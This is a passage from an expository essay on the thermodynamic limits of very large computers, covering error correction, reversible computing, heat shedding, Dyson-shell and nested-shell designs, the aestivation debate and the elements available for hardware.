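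E = kT × ln(10¹⁵) = 35 kT

For a year at 10⁴⁰ operations per second, with an average of one error, the barrier must be:

E = kT × ln(3.2 × 10⁴⁷) = 109 kT

Making the barrier only about three times as high reduces the error rate by a factor of 3 × 10³². Another 7 kT would reduce it to one error in a thousand years. At 300 K, 109 kT is 2.8 electronvolts, a little less than the energy of the bond between two carbon atoms.

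Idle memory needs higher energy barriers than processing does, because thermal noise can flip a bit whether or not the machine is using it. Atoms in a solid vibrate about 10¹³ times per second. If each vibration counts as one chance for a bit to flip, 10⁴⁵ bits would have 3 × 10⁶⁵ chances in a year, and limiting errors to one a year would take a barrier of 151 kT. That is 3.9 electronvolts, slightly more than the energy needed to break a carbon–carbon bond, so several bonds might have to hold each bit in place.

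The barrier must also be wide enough to stop tunnelling. By the standard approximation, an electron has a one in 3 × 10⁴⁷ chance of tunnelling through a barrier of 2.8 electronvolts that is about 6 nanometres wide. A carbon atom is 22,000 times as heavy as an electron, so a barrier 0.04 nanometres wide would stop it just as well. Mechanical logic can therefore be smaller than equally reliable electronic logic.

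A high barrier doesn't have to produce much heat, because a reversible circuit can recover most of the switching energy by lowering and raising the barrier slowly. A conventional circuit, by contrast, loses energy comparable to the barrier's height whenever it switches. If each operation loses 109 kT, or 158 times the Landauer limit, a bare Earth at 300 K could shed the heat of only 5 × 10³⁵ operations per second.

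Molecular computers are a partial exception. They rely on thermal kicks to make progress, so their designers can't raise every barrier. They have to make the barriers to unwanted reactions much higher than those to wanted ones. But a backward step isn't an error in such a machine, and Earley expects this tolerance to reduce the number of faults that need correcting.

### Radiation and wear

No practical energy barrier would protect a component from a fast particle. An alpha particle from the decay of uranium or thorium carries around 5 million electronvolts, or 200 million kT at room temperature. It travels perhaps 20 micrometres through rock, far enough to hit about 2,000 of the 10-nanometre components in Earley's example. Von Neumann assumed in his calculations that parts fail independently, but an alpha particle would damage neighbouring parts together, so a machine would have to store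 its spare copies well apart.

To estimate roughly how much heat the repairs would produce, suppose the builders made the whole machine from unpurified rock with as much uranium (13 parts per billion) and thorium (47 parts per billion) as the mantle.

1. Each kilogram would emit about 2.4 alpha particles per second, counting the decay products of both elements.
2. Each kilogram holds 1.8 × 10²⁰ components, so a given component would be hit about once in a billion years.
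3. A component contains around 100,000 atoms. Rebuilding it completely, at 5 electronvolts per atom, would take 8 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules.
4. An Earth-sized machine would suffer 2.9 × 10²⁸ hits per second, and the repairs would give off about 2 × 10¹⁵ W.

This is 1% of the heat that a bare Earth can shed at 300 K. The figure should be too high for alpha particles, since most hits would damage only a small part of a component. Removing the uranium and thorium would reduce it much further.

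Chemical damage could be far worse. Human DNA loses roughly 10,000 bases per cell per day, out of about 13 billion. If a molecular component with 100,000 atoms deteriorated at the same rate per atom, it would need a repair about once a year, a billion times as often as in the alpha-particle estimate. Warm water speeds up the damage to DNA, so a dry machine made of diamond-like material should last much longer. Nobody has built such a machine, so its rate of wear is the largest unknown in these estimates.

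### Why correcting an error gives off heat

Error correction discards information. When a circuit compares three copies of a bit and replaces the odd one out, it keeps no record of which copy was wrong. A reversible voting gate avoids this by turning its three inputs into three outputs. One output is the majority value, and the other two hold enough information to restore the inputs. The machine then has to store those two extra outputs or erase them.

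Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, describe error correction using a memory tape that starts out blank. The machine swaps each error onto the tape, which requires no erasure but makes the tape a little more random. When the tape is full, the machine has to blank it again. Erasing each bit of error uses up one bit of negentropy, a measure of how far a system is from maximum entropy. The paper is part of a dispute about whether a civilization should wait for a colder universe before it computes, but the rule applies at any time.

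If errors are rare, correcting them requires very little heat to be released. An operation with error probability p adds −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits of uncertainty. For p = 10⁻¹⁵ this is 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ bits, so perfectly efficient correction would release 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ times the Landauer limit for erasing one bit, per operation.

A cruder method releases more heat, because it erases a full bit at each check even when it finds no error. A machine that ran three copies and reset two of them to match the majority after every step would release at least twice the Landauer limit each time, which would cancel the whole benefit of reversible computing. If it voted only once every million steps, the resets would add less than 1% to the friction heat in Earley's Earth-sized example. With a reliable voter, the chance of error would still fall from 10⁻¹⁵ to about 3 × 10⁻²⁴ per step. A reversible machine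 should therefore use parts reliable enough that it rarely has to check them.

### Without blank memory, noise wins

Aharonov, Ben-Or and colleagues (1996) proved in *Limitations of Noisy Reversible Computation* that a fully reversible machine cannot avoid erasure, except in short calculations, however many spare copies it stores at the start. In their model, every wire in a reversible circuit flips its bit with probability p at each time step, and all inputs, including any blank bits, are present at the start.

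The proof tracks the information in the circuit, defined as the number of bits minus their entropy. Reversible gates don't change this amount, but each round of noise multiplies it by at most (1 − 2p)². A circuit that starts with n bits of information therefore has less than (1 − 2p)²ᵐ × n bits after m steps. Once almost no information is left, the output is barely more likely to be right than a coin toss, whatever the input.

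For a machine with 10⁴⁵ bits and a 1% error rate, the bound on the length of a calculation is about 2,800 steps. Doubling the size of the machine adds only 17 steps, because the bound grows with the logarithm of the machine's size. With good hardware that has an error chance of 10⁻¹⁵ per step, the bound is 3 × 10¹⁶ steps, so the theorem still allows long calculations. But it means that adding extra copies is a very poor way to make them longer.

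The paper also describes a circuit that starts with 3ᵈ copies of each bit for a calculation of d steps. After each step, the circuit takes a majority vote in each group of three copies and continues with only the winners, so two-thirds of its working bits become useless each time. A machine that started with 10⁴⁵ copies of a single bit would have one left after 94 steps.

*Reversible cellular automata in presence of noise rapidly forget everything* (Taati, 2021) found that even this method fails for a machine with only local connections. The paper models the machine as a grid of cells that all update together, each according to the state of its neighbours. A region n cells across becomes indistinguishable from random noise after a number of steps proportional to log n, even on an infinite grid. In three dimensions, a cell that receives signals only from its immediate neighbours can depend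 on at most (2t + 1)³ cells after t steps. The voting scheme needs 3ᵗ copies, which exceeds this limit from the eighth step onward. The grid is the more realistic model for a planet-sized machine, because the machine's parts would exchange signals at limited speed through ordinary space.

Both results depend on the machine having no supply of new blank bits. Aharonov and colleagues note that a noisy reversible circuit is as powerful as an ordinary one if it can bring in fresh blank bits at any time. Once the machine has used up its original stock, it can make more only by erasing. Taati concludes that reliable computing on such grids requires some irreversibility, but leaves open how much. He also asks whether a machine that works on only a few bits at a time could escape the limit, since most of its data would face less noise. The idle data would still decay slowly. Gács (1986), in *Reliable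 Computation with Cellular Automata*, notes that information decays wherever a computer stores it, so the computer has to maintain it actively.

### How slowly to run

The square-root law for reversible machines rewards slow operation because friction falls as each step takes longer. But errors keep accumulating in the meantime. Bennett and colleagues observe that if errors occur at a constant rate, some step time must minimise the total cost. They describe the trade-off in words, and it is easy to write down. If a step takes τ seconds, its heat is:

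a/τ + bτ

If a step takes time τ, each element gives off heat a/τ + bτ per step, where a is a constant that describes friction and b is the heat per second from correcting the element's errors. The total is smallest when τ = √(a/b). Friction and correction then each contribute √(ab), so the least possible heat per step is 2√(ab). Running more slowly than this wastes energy, because the added heat from correcting errors is greater than the reduction in heat from friction.

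A reversible machine therefore gains by spreading its fuel over a longer time only until each step takes √(a/b). Bennett and colleagues conclude the same for a machine that is short of negentropy rather than hardware, and say that the trade-off would set the best rate for using up its store.

For Earley's molecular components at 300 K, with one attempted step per second, a is 2kT divided by the attempt rate, or 8.3 × 10⁻²¹ joule-seconds. The alpha-particle estimate gives b as 2 × 10⁻³⁰ W per component. The step that uses the least energy then takes about 17 hours and gives off roughly a ten-thousandth of the Landauer limit. The Earth-sized machine takes a step every 1.7 hours, and at this faster speed it loses far more energy to friction than to errors.

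### When a larger machine stops gaining from its volume

The following derivation is original. It treats heat from error correction like heat from leakage current, which each element gives off whether or not it is computing. The total rate follows the √(AV) law only until correction takes up half of the heat budget H. The rate then peaks at H/(2√(ab)) steps per second, a limit that grows only with surface area. A solid ball reaches this peak at a radius of 3h/(2nb), where h is the heat that each square metre of surface sheds and n is the number of elements per cubic metre.

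The table applies this to Earley's components at 300 K, using the two damage rates estimated above. The DNA-like case uses an assumed energy of 100 kT per repair.

| | Alpha particles in unpurified rock | Wear as fast as in human DNA |
|---|---|---|
| Correction heat per component | 2 × 10⁻³⁰ W | 1 × 10⁻²⁶ W |
| Best time per step | 17 hours | 15 minutes |
| Radius at which the area limit takes over | 330,000 km | 60 km |
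| Best rate for an Earth-sized ball | 1.8 × 10⁴¹ steps per second | 1.2 × 10⁴⁰ steps per second |
| Share of the ball worth using as active hardware | all of it | 1% |

If alpha particles were the only source of errors, the area limit would apply only above about 50 times Earth's radius, which is larger than any planet. Correcting those errors would slow an Earth-sized machine by about 0.5%. With DNA-like wear, the same machine would be far above the size at which the area limit applies. It would still compute about 150 times as fast as an irreversible machine at the Landauer limit, but 99% of its matter would be useless as active hardware, and adding more matter would not make it faster unless it also added cooling.

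Earley reaches a similar conclusion from the rate at which internal faults create entropy. She finds that the volume a machine can keep repaired is at most proportional to the heat it can shed, and therefore to its surface area. At her limit, repairs use the whole heat budget, while the best rate in the derivation above leaves half of it for computing, so her maximum volume is twice as large.

Earley gives a size up to which a reversible machine outperforms an irreversible one. In the derivation above, however, the advantage stops growing at the threshold but persists in larger machines, because the builders can leave the extra volume empty or fill it with inert material that needs no repair.

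### Quantum computers

Aharonov and colleagues prove that a quantum computer also needs fresh bits throughout the calculation to correct its errors. It must therefore keep discarding entropy, even though its gates are reversible.

The overhead is large because quantum bits, or qubits, are much less reliable than ordinary bits. In 2024 Google reported a memory that used 101 physical qubits to store one logical qubit, with an error rate of about 0.14% per cycle of checks. Lengthening each side of the grid of data qubits by two cut the error rate by a factor of about 2.1. If that pattern continued, an error rate of one in 3 × 10⁴⁷ would require a grid of 277 by 277 data qubits. Including the qubits that check for errors, that is about 150,000 physical qubits per logical qubit, close to the overhead of von Neumann's method with gates that fail 0.5% of the time.

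Better qubits would greatly reduce the number needed. If each enlargement of the grid cut the error rate tenfold, about 19,000 physical qubits would be enough.

Heat is a more serious obstacle than the number of qubits. About half of the qubits in such a grid detect errors, and the machine resets them after every cycle. If each logical qubit uses 150,000 physical qubits, a simple reset would release at least 75,000 times the Landauer limit per logical qubit in each cycle, before counting refrigeration or control electronics. An ordinary irreversible computer with barriers of 109 kT would release only 158 times the limit per operation. Earley's quantum design reduces the heat by having only some of its elements compute at any time, but it assumes far fewer errors than today's qubits make. With today's qubits, a planet-sized quantum computer would make sense only for problems that a quantum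 algorithm can solve in vastly fewer steps than an ordinary algorithm.

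## Should it run hot or cold, now or later?

A machine should run cold if it is short of energy and hot if it is short of radiating surface. When it runs also matters because the universe is cooling, and one group of theorists has argued that a patient civilization should save its energy until much later.

### Two rules for temperature

With a fixed stock of energy E, the machine can erase at most E/(kT ln 2) bits at temperature T, so halving the temperature doubles this limit.

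If energy is plentiful but the machine has a fixed radiating surface of area A, then at temperature T it can shed AσT⁴ watts and so erase AσT³/(k ln 2) bits per second. Doubling the temperature lets it erase bits eight times as fast.

The table applies both rules to a bare Earth that burns the deuterium in its oceans, 1.7 × 10³¹ joules.

| | At 300 K | At 1,000 K | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasures per joule | 3.5 × 10²⁰ | 1.0 × 10²⁰ | × 0.3 |
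| Heat radiated per square metre | 459 W | 56,700 W | × 124 |
| Erasures per second, whole planet | 8 × 10³⁷ | 3 × 10³⁹ | × 37 |
| Time until the fuel runs out | 2.3 million years | 19,000 years | ÷ 124 |
| Total erasures | 5.9 × 10⁵¹ | 1.8 × 10⁵¹ | × 0.3 |

The hot planet computes 37 times as fast, but it runs out of fuel after less than a third as many erasures.

*That is not dead which can eternal lie* (Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, 2017) expresses the same trade-off in terms of a machine's power P. For a fixed surface area, erasures per second rise as P^(3/4), while the total from a fixed store of energy falls as P^(−1/4). A machine with a deadline should therefore use its fuel at a constant rate that lasts until the deadline. Given a million years to use the oceans' deuterium, a bare Earth would use 5.4 × 10¹⁷ W and run at 369 K. Given a billion years, it could run at 66 K, if it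 shaded itself from the Sun, and erase 5.6 times as many bits, because the total grows only as the fourth root of the time available.

A machine with a steady power supply has a best temperature too. As a cold machine warms, its speed rises as T³ until its radiators can shed all the power it draws. Beyond that point, each erasure takes more energy as the machine warms, so its speed falls as 1/T. A bare Earth using 1.7 × 10¹⁷ W would be fastest at 278 K. A machine that can adjust its temperature will therefore tend to run where power and cooling both limit it.

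Temperature matters less to a reversible machine. If Earley's molecular components attempt steps equally often at every temperature, the square-root law gives a rate proportional to T^(3/2) with a fixed surface area and to T^(−1/2) with fixed power. Going from 300 K to 1,000 K would then multiply the rate by 6 with a fixed surface area and by 0.55 with fixed power.

### Why a refrigerator doesn't help

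A machine that keeps its processors cold and its radiators hot, to get the advantages of both, must use work to pump heat from cold to hot. Garrett (2026), in *Slysh haloes*, gives the minimum work as Q(T₂ − T₁)/T₁, where Q is the heat removed, T₁ is the temperature of the hardware and T₂ is that of the surroundings.

If the processors run at 10 K and the radiators at 300 K, removing each joule of heat takes 29 joules of work, and the radiators must emit all 30 joules. An erasure at 10 K releases 9.6 × 10⁻²³ joules. Multiplied by 30, that is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, the Landauer limit at 300 K. The radiator temperature therefore sets the energy needed for each erasure, whatever the temperature of the processors. Refrigeration can still help reduce errors or run superconductors.

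### Computing around a star

In Wright (2023), in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors*, the same reasoning gives the most computing that a machine could do with all of a star's light:

r = (4/3) × L/(kT ln 2) × (1 − T/T\*)

Here r is the number of bits erased per second, L is the star's power output, T is the temperature of the machine's radiating surface, T\* is the star's surface temperature, and k is Boltzmann's constant. Without its first and last factors, the expression is power divided by the Landauer limit.

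The factor 1 − T/T\* appears because starlight carries some entropy, which the machine has to get rid of along with its own. For a machine at 394 K around the Sun, whose surface is at 5,772 K, removing the starlight's entropy takes up 7% of the capacity.

The factor 4/3 comes from a property of thermal radiation and only appears to violate the Landauer limit. Heat that flows into a large body at temperature T carries 1/T units of entropy per joule, whereas radiation from a black surface at the same temperature carries a third more. Wright derives the factor by imagining a radiator that starts cold and warms as the computer adds heat to it. The first erasures happen at a low temperature and take less energy than the last. His 2020 review had left the factor out.

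A larger shell spreads the same light over more area, so it is cooler. Its temperature is T\* × √(R\*/R), where T\* is the star's surface temperature, R\* is the star's radius and R is the shell's. The formula gives the following results for the Sun, with distances in astronomical units (au), the distance from Earth to the Sun.

| Shell radius | Area, compared with 1 au | Temperature | Erasures per second | Compared with 1 au |
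|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 au | 0.01 | 1,245 K | 3.4 × 10⁴⁶ | 0.27 |
| 1 au | 1 | 394 K | 1.3 × 10⁴⁷ | 1 |
| 10 au | 100 | 124 K | 4.2 × 10⁴⁷ | 3.3 |
| 100 au | 10,000 | 39 K | 1.3 × 10⁴⁸ | 10.7 |

Moving the shell from 1 au to 10 au gives 3.3 times the computation but requires a hundred times the area. Moving it from 1 au to 0.1 au keeps 27% of the computation with a hundredth of the area, but the shell would be at 1,245 K, which is probably hotter than molecular machinery could withstand.

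For large shells, the rate grows only as the fourth root of the area, so if a shell's mass is proportional to its area, doubling the rate takes 16 times the mass. At one kilogram per square metre, the shell at 0.1 au would have about 4% of the Moon's mass, and the shell at 10 au nearly five times Earth's. A reversible machine could get more from the same matter by using it as hardware, because it would run ten times as fast with a hundred times the hardware.

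### Where to put a small amount of matter

If a builder has too little matter to surround the star, most of the light escapes, so energy isn't scarce and the aim is to get as much computation as possible from each square metre of panel. A panel close to the star uses more energy per erasure, but it also receives far more light.

Wright finds that a single satellite does the most work at about 1.6 times the star's radius, measured from the star's centre. For bit erasures, the same calculation gives a best distance of 1.8 times the star's radius. A panel there would reach about 4,300 K, so in practice the hardware's melting point limits how close it can orbit. A panel that worked at 1,000 K could orbit at 0.155 au and do about 15 times as many erasures per second as the same panel at 1 au. This gain follows the T³ rule, reduced slightly by the factor 1 − T/T\*.

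As the builder adds panels, they begin to shade one another. Panels on random orbits capture a share 1 − e^(−τ) of the light, where τ is their total area divided by the area of the sphere on which they orbit. The best arrangement for computing is a swarm about 70% as far from the star as a complete shell with the same area. That makes τ about 2, so the swarm captures 86% of the light. Wright concludes that each extra gram adds little once a swarm uses around 10% of the starlight, and he expects such structures to be fairly warm.

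Wright's conclusion assumes that matter is scarce and that most of it goes into panels. If processors made up most of the mass and already ran at top speed, moving closer to the star would give them power they couldn't use. He also assumes that the machine runs in a steady state, gets all its energy from the star and computes at the Landauer limit. A reversible machine could perform more operations, but he notes that it would still have to clear its errors, and the formula would give the maximum number it could clear per second.

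Wright also assumes ideal panels. An ordinary panel radiates some heat back, warming the star or neighbouring panels. Wright avoids this with optical circulators, devices that send light arriving from one direction out in another, so each panel takes in starlight without returning heat along the same path. He assumes such panels to find the limit physics allows, and he warns that real structures might look quite different.

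### Nested shells

In *Matrioshka Brains* (1999), the computer scientist Robert Bradbury described enormous computers built as shells around a star and named after Russian nesting dolls. Each outer shell would run on the waste heat of the shell inside it, so the design seems to get more computing from the same light.

Wright shows that the extra shells add nothing if the computers work at the Landauer limit. Take an inner shell at temperature T₁ and an outer one at T₂. The inner shell receives light at the star's temperature and the outer shell receives it at T₁, so their rates are:

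- inner shell: (4/3) × L/(k ln 2) × (1/T₁ − 1/T\*)
- outer shell: (4/3) × L/(k ln 2) × (1/T₂ − 1/T₁)

When the two shells' rates are added, the terms in 1/T₁ cancel, leaving the rate of a single shell at T₂. With shells at 1,000 K and 394 K around the Sun, the inner one does 4.4 × 10⁴⁶ erasures per second and the outer one 8.2 × 10⁴⁶. Their total is 1.26 × 10⁴⁷, the same as the outer shell would do without the inner one.

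The number of erasures depends only on how much the entropy of the light increases between the star and deep space. An inner shell uses up part of that increase, leaving less for the outer shell. With imperfect engines, adding the inner shell reduces the total. Wright considers engines with an efficiency of 1 − √(T/T\*), a common estimate for heat engines running at maximum power. The two shells in the example would then perform about 18% fewer erasures than the outer one alone.

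The result changes for computers that use far more energy than the Landauer limit. If an operation takes the same energy at any temperature, a machine gains by reusing energy. The work extracted in one shell becomes heat, and the next shell can turn part of that heat back into work. Around a star at 6,000 K, a single shell at 300 K can use 95% of the star's output as work. Adding an inner shell at 1,000 K raises the total to 153%, with less than 1% more area. Five shells at temperatures from 1,000 K down to 10 K would reach 356%.

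Today's chips use hundreds of millions of times as much energy per calculation as the Landauer limit, so nested shells would suit hardware like ours if it could run at 1,000 K. The shells become pointless as the hardware approaches the limit.

### The case for very cold machines

Some authors think advanced machines would run as cold as possible. Lacki (2016), in *Type III Societies (Apparently) Do Not Exist*, imagines a galaxy filled with artificial dust that absorbs all its starlight. The dust would radiate at a temperature at most about a kelvin above that of the cosmic microwave background, the 2.7 K radiation that fills space. He chose that temperature because a heat engine is more efficient when its cold side is colder.

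Moving the computer farther from its star to cool it would improve engine efficiency only slightly. An engine running between 5,000 K starlight and a 300 K radiator can already turn up to 94% of the energy into work, so a colder radiator could add at most 6 percentage points. The larger gain comes from the Landauer limit, which falls with temperature. In his 2020 review, Wright estimates that a shell cooled to about 4 K, the lowest temperature that surrounding starlight allows, could do a hundred times as much computing with the Sun's light as a shell at 1 au. But it would have a radius of roughly 10,000 au and about 100 million times the area.

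The builders could save mass by making the shell thinner, but sunlight would blow away any sheet lighter than about 0.8 grams per square metre unless they found a way to counter its pressure. At that density, Jupiter's mass would make a shell 2,900 au in radius with a temperature of about 7 K. (The review gives 30 au and 71 K, which doesn't follow from the density.) The shell could do nearly 60 times as much computing as one at 1 au, if such a thin film could hold processors.

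Garrett proposes a partial swarm instead, spread between about 100 and 3,000 au from a star like the Sun, where temperatures range from 28 K down to 5 K. At 10 K, each joule would allow thirty times as many erasures as at 300 K. Superconductors, which carry current without resistance, would also need no refrigeration. The better ones work below 93 K, a temperature an object reaches naturally about 9 au from the Sun.

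A cold computer would need enormous radiators. With two-sided panels, shedding one watt takes about 0.001 square metres at 300 K, 11 at 30 K and 425 at 12 K. Garrett accepts Wright's equations but doubts that mass would be the limit. He argues that a long-lived civilization short of energy would care more about computation per joule than per kilogram, and that comets and other small bodies could supply thin panels with little effort.

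This argument fits his own swarm poorly. The swarm would catch only a tiny fraction of its star's light, so its builders would be short of collectors, not light. A sheet at 550 au can erase about 23 times as many bits per joule as one at 1 au, but it receives 300,000 times less light, so the sheet at 1 au would erase about 13,000 times as many bits per second. Very cold computing makes more sense if other machines already use the light closer in, or if the power comes from a limited stock of fuel. Garrett says that which constraint limits a real civilization "cannot be settled a priori". His practical reason for proposing a search is that astronomers have looked mostly for warm structures.

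### Waiting for the universe to cool

The background radiation gets colder as the universe expands, so a machine that waits can reach temperatures that are impossible today. Sandberg and colleagues base their aestivation hypothesis on this cooling. To aestivate is to sleep through a hot season, as some animals do. The hypothesis is that advanced civilizations have already spread through large regions of space and are lying dormant until each joule can power more computation.

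By their calculation, the background will stop cooling in about 1.4 trillion years, at 2.67 × 10⁻³⁰ K. It can't get colder because the accelerating expansion of the universe produces faint radiation at that temperature. Erasing a bit would then take about 10³⁰ times less energy than at today's 2.7 K. Converting Earth's mass entirely to energy at that time would power more computation than converting the whole observable universe today.

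The hypothesis is meant to explain why people see no sign of aliens. It requires some civilizations to have matured long before humanity, expanded widely, settled their internal disagreements and kept control of their territory. Some of them must then choose to wait and leave no visible traces. They would lose little by letting the stars shine in the meantime, because a star radiates away less than 0.1% of its mass over its lifetime. This assumes that they could eventually turn the rest of the mass into energy.

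The factor of 10³⁰ is an upper limit, and the researchers who calculated it don't expect anyone to reach it. They consider a machine the size of a supercluster of galaxies, with a radius of about 160 million light years. Running on one watt, it would stay at 2.8 × 10⁻¹¹ K and could erase 3.8 × 10³³ bits per second. Near the universe's final temperature, it would need about 10¹⁷ years to radiate away the heat from a single erasure. They regard 10⁻⁸ K as more realistic, because below that temperature quantum tunnelling causes more errors than heat does, so further cooling doesn't make memory more reliable. The universe will reach 10⁻⁸ K in about 270 billion years, and an erasure will then take 270 million times less energy than at 2.7 K.

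A planet-sized machine would gain much less because its surface is so small. At 10⁻⁸ K, a bare Earth could shed only enough heat to erase three million bits per second, and burning the oceans' deuterium at that rate would take about 10⁴⁸ years. Protons may decay long before then, and Sandberg and colleagues take 10³⁴ years as the shortest time that might take. If the machine spread its fuel over 10³⁴ years, it would run at 0.00004 K and erase about 70,000 times as many bits as it could with the same fuel at 2.7 K.

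Also, only a machine with a stock of energy can wait. A machine that runs on sunlight has to use the energy as it arrives or lose it, because no battery could keep absorbing a star's whole output for long. Garrett estimates that chemical storage can hold around one electronvolt per atom. At that density, a battery with Earth's mass could hold only about 16 hours of the Sun's total output.

### Waste heat can go into any cold body

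Bennett and colleagues agree that waiting would benefit a civilization that has a store of pure work and can dump its waste heat only into the background radiation. But they argue that today's universe doesn't meet these conditions, because it is full of objects at different temperatures, and any set of objects that hasn't reached equilibrium can absorb more entropy.

Suppose a machine has two blocks, one at 400 K and the other at 100 K, and each needs 1,000 joules to warm by one kelvin.

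1. An engine between the blocks produces work as heat flows from the hot one to the cold one.
2. The machine uses the work to erase bits and puts the resulting heat into the cold block.
3. This continues until both blocks are at 250 K. No energy has left them, so the final temperature is the average.
4. The entropy of the blocks has risen by 1,000 × ln(250²/(400 × 100)) = 446 joules per kelvin. Dividing this by k ln 2 gives 4.7 × 10²⁵ erased bits.

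The machine uses up one bit of negentropy for each bit it erases, whatever the temperature of outer space, so it would gain nothing by waiting a trillion years for space to cool.

Sandberg and colleagues mentioned that a machine could erase information by using up something other than energy, such as a supply of aligned atomic spins. They thought the machine would probably have to do work to make such a supply unless it found one in nature. Bennett and colleagues consider most of the matter in the universe to be a supply of this kind.

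Sandberg and colleagues wrote that a civilization necessarily wastes energy when it cools part of itself below its surroundings. Bennett and colleagues dispute this, pointing out that a battery can drive a heat pump that cools one body and warms another, and that the temperature difference can later recharge the battery. A computer can therefore run cold to reduce errors without waiting for the universe to cool.

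According to Bennett and colleagues, a civilization benefits from waiting only after it controls all the matter it can reach, well enough to stop that matter from wasting its negentropy, and has used the matter up, so that everything is at the same temperature.

The argument for waiting still applies in part to a machine that radiates its heat into space. Once heat has entered the background radiation at today's temperature, the machine can't recover it and radiate it later, when the background is colder. To avoid this loss, the machine would have to store the heat in matter it controls. Earth could hold the heat for a while. Warming the whole planet by one kelvin takes about 6 × 10²⁷ joules, so a machine that produced as much heat as Earth receives in sunlight would take 1,100 years to do it. After a few hundred thousand years, though, the planet would be too hot and the machine would have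 to radiate.

### Greedy and patient strategies

Bennett and colleagues then ask what a civilization should do once its own matter has reached a single temperature, T_R. The only difference left to use is between this matter and the colder background, at temperature T. An engine between them can turn a share 1 − T/T′ of the heat into work, where T′ is the temperature of the matter as it cools. Adding up the work until T′ has fallen to T, and dividing by kT ln 2, gives the number of bits the civilization can erase:

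N = C/(k ln 2) × (T_R/T − 1 − ln(T_R/T))

The formula treats C, the heat needed to warm the matter by one kelvin, as constant. One example is a kilogram of rock at 300 K, with C equal to 1,000 joules per kelvin, as the background cools from 3 K to 0.03 K.

- **Greedy strategy.** The civilization runs the engine at once. T_R/T is 100, the expression in brackets is 94.4, and N is 9.9 × 10²⁷ bits. The rock is now at 3 K.
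- **Patient strategy.** The civilization insulates the rock and waits until the background reaches 0.03 K. T_R/T is 10,000, the expression is 9,990, and N is 1.0 × 10³⁰ bits, about 106 times as many.

The greedy civilization can't catch up by running the engine again whenever the background gets a little colder. If it runs the engine after every 1% drop, each run adds about ½ × 0.01² = 0.00005 to the expression in brackets. The whole fall to 0.03 K takes about 460 runs, which together add 0.02 to the original 94.4. Running it after every 0.1% drop would add only a tenth as much, because a smaller temperature difference wastes less heat but also produces far less work.

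In this situation, waiting does help, as Sandberg and colleagues claimed. But Bennett and colleagues show that even here a civilization could avoid waiting if it had some spare matter. It could build a large, empty, insulated container to trap some of the background radiation, then run its engine between its warm matter and the trapped radiation. It would put the waste entropy into the container instead of into open space. Because the radiation stays under the civilization's control, the process is reversible and no future opportunity is lost. The civilization could repeat this as long as it could find matter for more containers.

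### A reason to take inert matter

Rock at the same temperature as its surroundings can't power an engine, so it would have no thermodynamic value in a universe that didn't expand. Bennett and colleagues conclude that the cooling of the background gives the rock some value, because it can serve as the wall of a container. A civilization that wanted as much computation as possible would therefore have an added incentive to take control of everything it could reach, including matter that is "thermalized and inert".

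A rough estimate suggests that this incentive is very weak while better resources remain. A cubic metre of the present background radiation holds about two billion bits of entropy, and warming it from 2.7 K to 5.4 K would let it take in seven times that amount. A container of this radiation with a radius of 1 au could therefore absorb about 2 × 10⁴⁴ bits. Its walls would weigh 5% as much as Earth at one kilogram per square metre. The sunlight that reaches Earth could supply enough energy to erase the same number of bits at 300 K in about 40 days.

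The argument also rests on a simple model that treats the background as an unlimited cold reservoir and ignores how thinly its radiation will be spread as the universe expands. Bennett and colleagues say a better model might invalidate both the original hypothesis and their reply. Sandberg told them their summary of his argument was fair, and the original authors helped work out the details by email, but Bennett and colleagues note that the original authors don't necessarily endorse the model. Garrett, writing in 2026, still describes the best strategy as disputed.

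## Is there enough of the right elements?

Even a machine that controlled every rock within reach would have to build its hardware from the elements in those rocks. Matter appears only as mass in the formula for the machine's speed, but iron can't substitute for silicon. The machine could run out of one element while it still had plenty of the others.

### What hardware consists of

Today's computers contain very little silicon by weight. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) estimates which elements went into the Nvidia A100 processors that trained a family of language models. Copper makes up 94% of the combined mass of the top five elements, and silicon makes up 1%. Most of the copper is in the heat sink, a block of metal that carries heat away from the chip. *The Rising Unsustainability of AI Graphics Cards Production* (2026) also attributes nearly all of the A100's use of scarce metals to the heat sink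 and the circuit board. The server around the processors is mostly iron. *Expert Assessment* (2025) lists a standard server at 15.8 kg, including 12.3 kg of iron and its alloys and 2.7 kg of other metals.

A chip is a piece of silicon with insulating layers of silicon and oxygen, metal wires, and dopants, which are scattered atoms of elements such as phosphorus or boron that control how the silicon conducts. *Purer than pure* (Roussilhe, Pirson and colleagues, 2025) estimates that chipmakers now use more than 85% of all non-radioactive elements. Many of these are used to make the chip but don't end up in it, and others are present in minute amounts. A planet-sized machine would need quintillions of tonnes of its bulk elements and far less of its trace elements.

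Many designs for advanced hardware use carbon instead, as diamond-like solids or as graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. Sandberg cites an estimate by the nanotechnology researcher Eric Drexler that a carbon-based memory would need about ten atoms per bit. A kilogram of carbon has 5 × 10²⁵ atoms, so it could store 5 × 10²⁴ bits. Solar collectors could be silicon cells or light metal mirrors. Radiators need a light material that conducts heat well, such as aluminium or graphite.

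### What planets, asteroids and people contain

The table gives percentages by mass. *The Elemental Abundances (with Uncertainties) of the Most Earth-like Planet* (Wang, Lineweaver and Ireland, 2017) is the source for the whole-Earth figures. The other columns are rounded reference values. The Mercury figures come from models because nobody has a sample of the planet. The asteroid figures come from the most carbon-rich type of meteorite.

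| Element | Whole Earth | Continental crust | Mercury | Carbon-rich asteroids | Human body |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxygen | 30.8 | 47 | 13–15 | 46 | 65 |
| Iron | 31.2 | 5 | 60–65 | 18 | 0.006 |
| Silicon | 16.0 | 28 | 7–15 | 11 | trace |
| Magnesium | 15.1 | 3 | 6–8 | 10 | 0.03 |
| Aluminium | 1.5 | 8 | 1 | 0.9 | trace |
| Carbon | 0.26 (0.04–0.5) | 0.3 | not known | 3.5 | 18 |
| Phosphorus | 0.10 | 0.06 | not known | 0.1 | 1 |
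| Copper | 0.007 | 0.003 | not known | 0.01 | 0.0001 |

The estimate for carbon is the least certain of the major figures, because Wang and colleagues estimate that about 97% of Earth's carbon is in the core, where nobody can measure it directly. The core is less dense than pure iron, so it must contain some lighter elements, but several mixtures fit the evidence (Wilson, Davies and colleagues, 2025, *Constraining Earth’s core composition from inner core nucleation*). Carbon is a likely ingredient because it dissolves readily in liquid iron. *Carbon sequestration during core formation implied by complex carbon polymerization* describes how sinking iron may have carried most of the deep Earth's carbon down with it.

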